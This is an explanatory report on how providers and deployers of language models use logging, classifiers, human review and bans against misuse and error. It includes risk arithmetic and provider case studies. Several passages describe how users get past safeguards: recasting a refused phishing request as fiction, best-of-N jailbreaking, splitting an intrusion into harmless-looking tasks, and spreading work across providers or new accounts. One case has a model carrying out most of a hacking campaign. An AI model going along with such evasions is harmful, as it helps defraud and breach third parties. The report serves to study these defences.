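# Logging and human review as safeguards for deployed language models

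## What are process controls, and what risks are they meant to reduce?

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a written request, or prompt. Companies that offer or use such models store prompts and answers, search these records for abuse, and ask employees to check the model's answers before anyone acts on them. A process control is a procedure or piece of engineering like these, which works around the model and leaves the model itself unchanged. The main examples are logging (keeping the records) and human review. They are meant to reduce harm from deliberate abuse and from mistakes.

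### An ordinary deployment

Olsen (2026), in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*, reported that patients' messages to their doctors rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. Some clinicians now have a language model draft the replies. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, summarised a study of one such tool, which found that clinicians answered faster but did no less work after hours.

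Suppose a hospital buys a tool of this kind, and a clinician reads, corrects and sends each draft. The provider is the company that develops the model and offers access to it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work or product, in this case the hospital. The clinician is the user. The patient doesn't use the model but has the most to lose from a bad answer.

European law defines "provider" a little differently. Under the EU's AI Act, the term also covers a body that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name (European Commission, *Article 3*). A hospital could therefore become the legal provider of its assistant without having trained any model.

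Who can keep records depends on where the model runs. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that runs Alibaba's Qwen3 model entirely inside its own network. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened the assistant to everyone, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it in five months. Alibaba doesn't see these conversations, so only the hospital can log and review them. Yuksel also found that staff gave less feedback once the tool became routine, and concluded that hospitals need automated monitoring as well as voluntary reports.

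Even when the provider runs the model, it may know little about the work the model is doing. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, notes that developers often lack information about how customers will use a system, while deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer never considered.

### Misuse and error

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm or break the provider's rules, such as when a hospital employee has the drafting tool write fraudulent emails in the hospital's name. An error is a false, incomplete or unsuitable output that nobody intended, such as a draft that tells a patient on blood thinners to take ibuprofen.

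The AI Act's category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" can include both deliberate misuse and error. It covers any use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, whether or not the user means harm. A clinician who pastes a scan report into a tool built for appointment queries might well fall under it. In the narrower sense, misuse requires bad intent, so any harm that followed would count as error.

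Who can check a model's output depends on whether the risk is error or misuse. A user who wants a correct answer is usually the first person able to see that it is wrong. But someone misusing the model wants the harmful output and will rephrase the request until the model produces it. Asking that person to review the answer is pointless, so someone else has to detect the misuse, usually from the logs alone. Logging therefore mainly guards against misuse, while review before use mainly guards against error. Logs can also help with errors, for example by helping a hospital trace how a wrong dose reached a patient, and review will stop some misuse if an editor has to approve every text that a public chatbot drafts.

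### Changing the model, or working around it

The alternative to a process control is a model-level improvement, which changes the model itself, usually through training, to make it more accurate or less willing to help with harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of AI risks and safeguards, treats a safer model as the first line of defence and external monitoring and control as the second. It does not recommend relying on either alone. Users can still get harmful answers out of safety-trained models by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps, and human overseers tend to trust a system more than it deserves (automation bias).

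Automated filters share features with both approaches. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that screens prompts or answers and can block them immediately. Like a process control, it leaves the main model unchanged, but it needs no human reviewer, and its developers improve it by training.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical provider might combine these controls. The provider trains its assistant to refuse dangerous requests. One filter screens each prompt and another screens the answer, and both block and log what they catch. A user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. A human reviews the recorded incidents only if they are bad enough, and then reports the user to the authorities. Every 24 hours, the provider adds newly discovered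 ways of getting past the safeguards to the training data of both the assistant and the filters, so these findings also change the model. People see a tiny fraction of the traffic in this design, whereas in the hospital a person sees every draft.

### Preventing, detecting, responding

A control can prevent a harmful event, detect it, or respond to it. A clinician who corrects a model's draft before sending it prevents harm. An analyst who reads last week's conversations can detect misuse, and banning the user is a response.

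A log does none of this on its own. If nobody searches the database that holds the fraudulent emails, the record doesn't help the people who received them. Some users will behave better because they know the system is recording them, but presumably only while they believe somebody is reviewing the logs.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a widely used list of the most serious weaknesses in web applications, included "Security Logging and Monitoring Failures" in the 2021 edition. OWASP notes in *A09:2021* (2021) that this weakness is hard to test for, and that testers often have to ask whether anyone noticed their mock attack. OWASP renamed the category "Logging & Alerting Failures" in the 2025 edition (MITRE, *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A09:2025*), which puts more emphasis on telling someone about a problem.

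OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who build on its models, gives an example of detection tied to a response. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. A customer that repeatedly reaches the high-risk range gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the customer's access to the model. The delay gives an honest customer time to find the one bad user among thousands, but it also lets a dishonest customer continue for up to a week.

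### Residual risk

Whether such arrangements are adequate depends on how much harm is left once they have all acted. This is the residual risk, which NIST defines as the risk remaining after treatment. For a model in regular use it comes to a product of four factors:

residual risk = number of uses × share harmful or wrong × share not caught × harm per case

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful or wrong before any checking. The catch rate is the share of those cases that a check finds, so the third factor is one minus the catch rate.

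In a hypothetical example, a hospital sends 100,000 model-drafted replies a year, 2% of the drafts contain a mistake that matters, and clinicians catch 70% of these. Of the 2,000 bad drafts, 600 reach patients. If the clinicians caught 85%, 300 would. A model that made half as many mistakes would have the same effect, provided the clinicians kept checking as carefully as before.

| Factor | For misuse | For error |
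|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | All requests or accounts; one abusive project may run across many of them | Outputs that somebody relies on |
| Share harmful or wrong | Usually small; grows if word spreads that a model is easy to abuse | Depends on the model and the difficulty of the task |
| Share not caught | Includes cases found only after the damage | Mistakes that the reviewer lets through |
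| Harm per case | From a nuisance email to mass casualties | Often limited to one patient or one document, though the same mistake can recur |

The product can mislead because it multiplies averages, which don't reflect how harmful the missed drafts are. Suppose that 1,900 of the 2,000 bad drafts are trivial, with a harm of 1 each, and 100 are dangerous, with a harm of 100 each. Clinicians catch 70% of the trivial drafts but only 40% of the dangerous ones, whose mistakes are subtler. Their overall catch rate is 68.5%, and the formula gives a residual harm of about 3,750. Calculating the harm separately for each group and adding the results gives 6,570.

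The number of misuse attempts can also vary. Clymer and colleagues estimate risk as the expected number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. They define an attempt as an amateur spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The chance of success rises with the time invested, and safeguards lower it by taking up some of that time. If a person needs ten days of unhindered help to reach a given chance of success, and getting past the safeguards for the same requests takes another twenty, reaching that chance takes thirty days. Many people will have given up by then. On this view, a safeguard can be worth having even if a determined attacker eventually beats it. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it is less useful where a few answers are enough to do the damage.

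Estimates of both kinds of risk also need a baseline. Clymer and colleagues subtract the harm that would happen if nobody had released the assistant. For errors, the comparison is with people working unaided, since tired clinicians also write bad replies. NIST warns that this comparison is difficult to make systematically because AI systems perform tasks differently from humans.

Safeguards are adequate if the residual risk is below a level that someone has decided to accept. Calculating the risk does not determine that level. NIST's framework does not prescribe one, and Clymer and colleagues leave it to the developer to set. Under either approach, the patients who bear the remaining risk rarely have a say in what level is accepted.

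### Where the practice came from

OpenAI developed much of this toolkit between 2020 and 2022. In June 2020 the company began to offer its GPT-3 models through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send prompts to a model on the provider's machines. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for doing this rather than publishing the models for anyone to download: selling access would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such large models, and the company could respond to misuse by restricting access at any time, which it could not do after releasing a model.

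OpenAI required a review before any application could go live. It asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who its end users were, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. It also listed features that could make an application safer, including a human in the loop, limits on the length of inputs and outputs, content filters and active monitoring.

The staff reviewed applications rather than the text those applications generated because there was too much text to read. By March 2021, GPT-3 was running in more than 300 apps and producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. A small team could review a few hundred apps, but reading all the output would have taken 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

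In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its API, which it credited to progress on safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). By then, these included a free content filter for developers. OpenAI banned all adult content because it said its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

OpenAI's retrospective *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes a control that failed. The company had worried most about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. Earlier campaigns had employed people to write long misleading articles, so OpenAI capped the length of the text its models would produce. It then ran a pilot study of long-form generation and found that the caps had little effect on rule violations. It came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger. OpenAI gave no figures for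 the pilot, but it had little reason to invent a failure of its own safeguard.

The misuse OpenAI found also differed from what it had prepared for. It reported stopping hundreds of actors, whose purposes were much more varied than disinformation and included spam for dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies. It admitted that it had been slow to act where it had no clear policy. This is good evidence that guesses made before release are a poor guide to what monitoring should look for. It is weaker evidence about what misuse was really like, because it covers only the actors who were caught, and a careful influence operation is surely harder to spot than medical spam. OpenAI also believed that its approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one, but it published no numbers that would let anyone check.

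Three months later, the model developers OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published joint recommendations. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) sets out different measures for misuse and unintended harm. To prevent misuse, providers should publish rules of use and enforce them with rate limits (caps on how much a customer can request in a given time), content filters, approval of applications before launch and monitoring for unusual activity. These measures don't change the model itself. To reduce unintended harm, providers should evaluate the model thoroughly, reduce bias in its training data and train it on human feedback. They should also document known weaknesses, because some can't be prevented.

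Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied statements of support for the recommendations, which were voluntary and expected to change significantly. The measures against unintended harm do not include reviewing individual outputs before use, although OpenAI had named a human in the loop as a safeguard two years earlier. The closest measure is advice to document safe practice for each kind of use, which leaves the deployer to check any particular answer.

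## How do logs lead to action against misuse?

The monitoring that providers recommended in 2022 is now a series of mostly automated steps that starts with a stored prompt and can end with a banned account. Microsoft documents these steps for Azure OpenAI, a cloud service that businesses pay to use OpenAI's models. Microsoft does the provider's share of the monitoring because it runs the models on its own machines and doesn't pass the prompts to OpenAI.

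Suppose a small company has built a writing assistant on Azure OpenAI. One of its users asks for a text message in which a bank's fraud team tells a customer to confirm a payment. The model writes it, which is reasonable because a bank employee might want such a message. The user then asks for versions in the names of six other banks, each with a link to a page that collects passwords. The model refuses, so the user tries again, saying the messages are for a novel.

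### What the log records

A provider's log contains prompts and answers. OpenAI's logs for its own API may also contain data derived from this text, such as the results of automated classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). On Azure, each request carries the ID of the customer's resource (the installation the customer rents), and Microsoft's reviewers look up individual requests by request ID.

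Besides the text of the requests, an investigator needs to know which account sent them, to connect the innocent first request with the six that followed. The times are needed to tell whether a person typed the requests over an afternoon or a script sent them in four seconds. The investigator also needs the model version, because providers replace their models often and the novel trick has to be tested on the model that received it.

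If the model is an agent, which carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, the log also needs to include the commands it sent to other software (tool calls) and the results. An agent's last message may read "the campaign is ready" when it has already sent 3,000 harmful texts. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, part of a security guide, treats all three kinds of record as material for detecting misuse.

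### How long the records last

OpenAI keeps its API logs for up to 30 days by default. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same 30-day storage period for business customers who use its Claude models through the API. If a classifier flags a chat as breaking the rules, however, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same longer periods for consumers. After two years, a reviewer could therefore still see that an account had scored badly but could no longer read what the user wrote.

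Microsoft's current documentation gives no storage period. An earlier version gave a period of up to 30 days, and Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, asked on Microsoft's help forum what had happened to that sentence. A moderator employed by Microsoft replied that the 30 days still applied. This is weak evidence of a data policy because it is only a forum reply and is now almost two years old.

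Some business customers have an arrangement under which the provider stores no prompts or answers. Anthropic restricted this arrangement in June 2026 for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and by default requires their prompts and answers to be stored for at least 30 days, with temporary exceptions for some customers.

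| Service | Ordinary prompts and answers | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days by default | Longer if needed to prevent harm; no fixed limit |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Claude consumer apps | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Anthropic's most capable models | At least 30 days by default | Longer during a safety investigation |
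| Azure OpenAI | No period in current documentation; up to 30 days according to a Microsoft moderator in February 2025 | No period in current documentation |

### Classification and scoring

On Azure, classifiers examine each prompt and answer as the model runs, and assign a category of harm and a level of severity. Filters can block an answer at this point. The same results also go into a slower process, in which Microsoft's algorithms score the customer's use over time based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreaks, which are attempts to get the model to break its rules, count as a sign of intent.

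In the example, the first message about a payment would probably add nothing to the score. The user's story about the novel might add little the first time and much more by the tenth attempt. Microsoft does not give the weights or the threshold, which is understandable, since a fraudster could use them to avoid detection.

Anthropic can also intervene during the conversation. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers that run at once, each of which detects one type of violation. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam, the system can add instructions to Claude's prompt that steer the answer. In a narrow set of cases, the system stops the answer altogether.

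### The second look

A high score does not yet lead to a penalty. Microsoft may take a sample of the flagged prompts and answers for review, and by default another AI model reviews them. An employee reads them only if the automated review is not confident enough or isn't available. The employee must use a secured workstation, and a manager must approve the access. For customers in the European Economic Area, the employee must also be located there.

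Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* similarly limits the reading of business data to a small set of approved reviewers, and a tamper-proof log records each time one of them opens a conversation.

OpenAI's April 2026 account of its practice describes a larger role for human reviewers. They read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems may pick up a warning sign without capturing intent or nuance. In the example, a reviewer would need to read the whole afternoon's exchanges to see the seven banks and the working link, because the last prompt alone makes the user look like a novelist.

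### The decision

Once Microsoft has confirmed enough abuse, it emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. If the customer does neither, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access. On ChatGPT, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the answer, and bans accounts only for egregious behaviour. It can also ban the person's other accounts, and it tries to stop them from opening new ones. In rare cases, a provider reports the user to the authorities.

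Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. That is about 63,000 a day, so automated systems presumably made most of these decisions. The total is a poor measure of dangerous use because it also includes accounts banned for breaking the terms of service in other ways or for using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000. These figures don't establish how often Anthropic banned users wrongly. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but that probably overstates the error rate because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The reversals come to 0.4% of all bans, which may understate the error rate because some wrongly banned users could have gone to a competitor instead of appealing.

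### What one prompt cannot show

A request to click a button on a web page may come from someone testing the page or from a click farm defrauding advertisers. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues used this example to explain why Anthropic needed a new kind of monitoring when it let Claude operate a computer in October 2024. A classifier that scores one exchange at a time cannot separate the two cases, because the exchanges can be identical and only their repetition distinguishes the click farm.

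Their system first uses a model to condense each exchange, which may be as long as a book, into a few hundred tokens (word fragments) that describe what the user wanted and what happened. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so the model can then write a report on the whole account. The report sorts the possible harms into tiers and cites the exchanges that support its conclusions. The tiers determine which accounts a person reviews.

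Anthropic's staff compared the short summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. They found it harder to check the reports on whole accounts. Reviewers read the report first and opened the underlying prompts only if they agreed that it suggested a possible violation. This is a good way to find false alarms, but if a report left out the abuse, the reviewer had no reason to open that account. The conclusion that the reports were "highly reliable" therefore rests mainly on accounts whose reports already suggested a violation.

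The method can also find harms that nobody thought to list. For example, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions did not precisely cover.

Other kinds of misuse are just as hard to see in one exchange. In best-of-N jailbreaking, a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Each failed attempt looks like a single refused prompt. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes OpenAI's example of someone asking a series of questions that each resemble ordinary research but together suggest preparation for a cyberattack. Someone using a company's stolen login may write normal prompts, in which case only the change from the company's usual traffic is suspicious.

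Providers have an interest in justifying the data they keep, but two rivals with opposite sales pitches agree that they need some context over time to detect risks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI still maintained this while offering business customers an alternative to Anthropic's storage rule.

### Why most flags are false

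Dangerous conversations are rare, so most of the conversations that even an accurate classifier flags will be harmless. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones. If 100 out of 10 million conversations are dangerous, it would flag 90 of those and about 10,000 harmless ones.

share of flags that are real = 90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

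If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and reads for six hours a day, they can review 72 flags a day, so all the flags would take one person 140 days. If the 10 million conversations are a single day's traffic, the provider needs 140 reviewers every day. Each reviewer would find a real case about once every day and a half, after reading more than a hundred false flags.

Even if the classifier found all 100 dangerous conversations, just under 1% of flags would still be real. Halving the false-positive rate would cut the reviewers' work nearly in half.

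Providers therefore put a second automated stage between the classifier and the human reviewers. This stage can use a larger, slower model because it has to read only 10,090 conversations instead of 10 million. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and clears 98% of the false flags, 81 real cases and 200 false flags remain, which four reviewers can read in a day.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Real cases flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Days of one reviewer's work |
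|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 140 |
| With a second model that clears 98% of false flags | 81 | 200 | 29% | 4 |
| With a second model that clears 80% of false flags | 81 | 2,000 | 4% | 29 |

The second model saves work, but it also wrongly clears nine dangerous conversations, raising the number missed from 10 to 19. The 98% may also be optimistic. The first classifier misjudges difficult conversations, such as a thriller writer's questions about poison, and a second model with similar training may well misjudge them too. The last row of the table shows how quickly the work grows if it does.

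Scoring whole accounts is another way to reduce the number of flagged conversations to review. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 200,000 accounts with 50 each, and the provider reviews only accounts with at least three flags. If false flags fell at random, only about four harmless accounts would reach that threshold. An account with 20 dangerous conversations would get about 18 flags.

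But false flags are concentrated among certain users. A toxicologist, for example, will set off the classifier week after week. And if the 100 dangerous conversations came from 100 people who each asked once, the three-flag rule would miss nearly all of them. Counting flags works well against fraud, spam and persistent jailbreaking, where the abuser has to keep coming back. A rare and very serious request should reach a reviewer even if it is never repeated, which is presumably one reason Microsoft also scores severity.

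The provider can't easily measure its own catch rate, either. In the example, the classifier alone misses 10 dangerous conversations, which are among almost 10 million unflagged ones. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would take as long to read as all the flagged ones, and would have about a 1% chance of including any of the 10. In practice, a provider has to test the classifier on dangerous conversations written by its own staff, and hope that real abusers write in a similar way.

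When software matches an upload to a known child abuse image, the match is rarely wrong, even when very few uploads are illegal. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child exploitation reports, in the first half of 2026. In 12,614 of these cases, its software had matched an uploaded image to a list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. No comparable list exists for newly worded requests for help with a fraud or a weapon.

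### After the answer

By the time anyone reviews a log, the user has read the answer. A user who gets a fraudulent message by claiming it is for a novel has the message before the account's score changes, and a ban stops only later requests. A filter that runs during the conversation can withhold an answer, but it must act within moments, using only the evidence available at that point.

A ban, like the delays in Clymer and colleagues' model, is most effective against misuse that takes a long time. If the person needed only a single answer, the log can still help investigators identify them and perhaps warn the victims. Monitoring can also improve later prevention. Anthropic, for example, uses its account reports to decide where it needs more classifiers that act immediately.

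Investigators can use logs only while they are stored. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigations that begin with information from partners or public sources, as well as with the company's own detection tools. If a tip arrives 40 days after a conversation that no classifier flagged, a 30-day log no longer contains that conversation. Such a log also never contains the whole of a project that an abuser spreads over several months.

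### The deployer's own logs

In the example, Microsoft emails the company that built the writing assistant, which may have thousands of users. Microsoft can see that the requests came through this company's resource, but the users' names and logins are in the company's own system. To find the fraudster, the company has to match the flagged requests with its own log. If it kept none, it can tell Microsoft little about who sent them. Qiyang (2024), in *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*, announced a Microsoft tool that helps customers spot potentially abusive users in their traffic.

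A deployer can also record what happened after the model answered. A hospital, for example, can store which clinician received a draft, what the clinician changed and which patient got the reply, while the provider sees only the draft. But a deployer sees only its own traffic. If a fraudster divides the work among writing assistants from five companies, each company sees what looks like a minor problem. A provider that serves all five might notice the same wording and the same link.

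Newer arrangements give more of the work to the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this data, and the customer's staff review what it flags. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more.

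This suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a stolen login, since the bank's staff know what each employee should be doing. It is less reassuring if the customer itself is the abuser. OpenAI could still cut off such a customer based on the alert, but nobody outside the customer's organisation would have read the conversations.

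## How much misuse does log monitoring stop?

Published evidence doesn't show how much misuse log monitoring stops. Most of that evidence comes from providers' own threat reports, which cover only the operations the providers found, often after some of the harm had happened.

Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted over 40 networks the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. Anthropic alone bans about 63,000 accounts a day, so the published cases are a tiny part of enforcement.

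### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude's training to refuse such work failed, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work with little human help.

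Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the campaign reached. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so the time to detection is unknown. It says only that the group avoided notice for long enough to launch the campaign, and that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group's software sent several requests per second, far more than a person could type. This volume presumably helped Anthropic detect it, so a slower group might have gone unnoticed for longer.

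Monitoring didn't necessarily save the 25 or so organisations that the group targeted but didn't breach, since their own defences may have held. Claude also hampered the attackers by inventing results, such as passwords that didn't work. The bans probably came too late for the organisations that the group did breach, because there is evidence that it had already handed its access to other teams, and banning a Claude account doesn't remove that access. The warnings to victims may well have done more good than the bans, and Anthropic needed its records of Claude's activity to know whom to warn.

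### Copying Claude through false accounts

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but doing it secretly with a competitor's model breaks the competitor's rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had copied Claude's abilities this way, using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges.

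That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in ordinary work. The accounts looked suspicious only when Anthropic examined them together. Variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, and some accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests.

Anthropic doesn't give a time to detection for this case either, but it caught MiniMax's campaign in progress, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges in the campaign and followed it through to the model's launch, so early detection evidently didn't stop MiniMax from finishing the model.

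In September 2026, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It published exchange counts for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
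| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought exchanges from resellers |

DeepSeek's second count is about 80 times its first, and Moonshot's is about seven times its first. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and Anthropic doesn't say how long a period the February counts cover. But the February bans didn't end the copying.

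At this scale, even a short delay allows a lot of copying. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so one day at the peak gave it almost a fifth as many exchanges as Anthropic had counted for all three companies in February. Some of the delay may be deliberate. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time, which presumably takes a while. The copying continues while Anthropic investigates, but if it bans accounts too early, it learns little and the copier opens new ones.

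Anthropic has an interest in these claims because it competes with the companies it names and used the February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It described the evidence behind its attributions, such as internet addresses and request metadata, but did not publish the data. Its counts are easier to trust than its attributions, since it can count its own accounts without knowing who controls them.

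OpenAI has had a similar problem. Its report *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, dates the earliest activity it observed to the first week of July. OpenAI responded at most about 12 weeks later. *ChatGPT under attack?* (The News International, 2026) reported more than 15,000 accounts. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that the company offered no hard evidence. According to Anthropic, Google also published a tracker of such copying in 2026.

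### How much harm comes before the ban

Distillation mainly hurts the provider, although Anthropic argues that copied models lose its safeguards and so endanger others. Fraud, hacking and propaganda have more immediate victims, so the timing of a ban matters even more in these cases.

Some of the operations that OpenAI banned had achieved very little. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably based in China, that wrote social media posts against American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts there were. Most of the posts it found drew little or no response, so the bans can't have prevented much harm unless the campaigns were about to become more effective.

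Other operations had already succeeded. In October 2026, OpenAI banned Russian and Iranian accounts that it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators had used ChatGPT to write internal reports claiming that news outlets had carried their false stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one. OpenAI looked into these claims, which the operators could have exaggerated for their bosses, and found that stories placed in established media did seem to reach a wider audience than fake social media accounts.

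Hackers can do their damage within hours. Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to leak it. In one breach, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. They also stole an API key, the code that lets a customer's software use its Claude account, and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case, a political activist ran a campaign for a month using only stolen keys. Anthropic doesn't say when it first noticed the affiliates or the activist, but three weeks is enough time for many breaches as fast as the first.

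### Where banned users go

A person whose account is banned can often get another. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 false accounts belonging to Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Even a thorough response to misuse may achieve little, as one of Anthropic's biological cases shows. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the associated accounts, helped to take down the networks that hid the users' location, and informed other AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, which now sent biology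 questions to more permissive models.

Some users return after being banned. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in October 2024, and its report *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes banning the operation again after it returned. The report also found that the operation was using other companies' AI tools to make videos. The operators in OpenAI's June 2026 report planned backup social media accounts from the start. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (August 2026) reported that OpenAIblocked new registrations as well as existing accounts when it acted against a scam network in Cambodia, to make returning harder. Anthropic can require suspicious users to verify their identity. Neither measure helps much if the user moves to a different provider or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without supervision.

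A banned user who comes back has still lost time and perhaps money, since false accounts need email addresses, payment cards and internet connections that don't look suspicious. None of the providers has published an estimate of these losses. They might be enough to make an amateur give up, but Alibaba evidently accepted them as a normal business expense.

### Harmless-looking parts

Careful users can also avoid being banned. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers' software broke each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The attackers controlled the part of the software that combined the results and so showed what they were for.

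A dating scam that Anthropic found in April 2026 was even harder to see in individual conversations. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people who talked to at least 25,000 users in about 2.36 million messages. The instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion app, and neither the deception nor the charges to users were visible in any one exchange. The studio used other companies' models for other jobs, such as making profile pictures, so no provider could see the whole operation in its logs.

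Organised groups commonly seem to spread their work across platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that some actors use different models for different stages of their work. Stolen keys also make misuse harder to detect, because the abuser's requests are mixed with a legitimate customer's. Providers' published reports are therefore biased towards operations that were large, repetitive or careless, and are poor evidence that careful misuse is rare.

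### The providers' reply

Providers say that catching misuse has value even if they don't know how much they miss. They disrupt the operations they find, use what they learn to improve their classifiers, and share technical indicators, such as the web addresses an attacker uses, so that others can recognise the same group. OpenAI argued in the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that sharing its findings strengthens defences across the internet.

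Log monitoring can be useful even when nobody knows what share of misuse it detects, and there is some evidence for this. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic attribute some of the February copying. After the dating scam, Anthropic gave the details to the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. The reports that Russian operators wrote with ChatGPT helped link the operators to campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

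The clearest examples of prevention, however, come from automated filters that blocked requests. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, because the safeguards spoiled its results. But its staff switched to an older Claude model and a rival's model whose safeguards they considered weaker. A researcher working on a dangerous form of bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Past investigations may have helped Anthropic build these filters, but Anthropic hasn't measured how much they helped.

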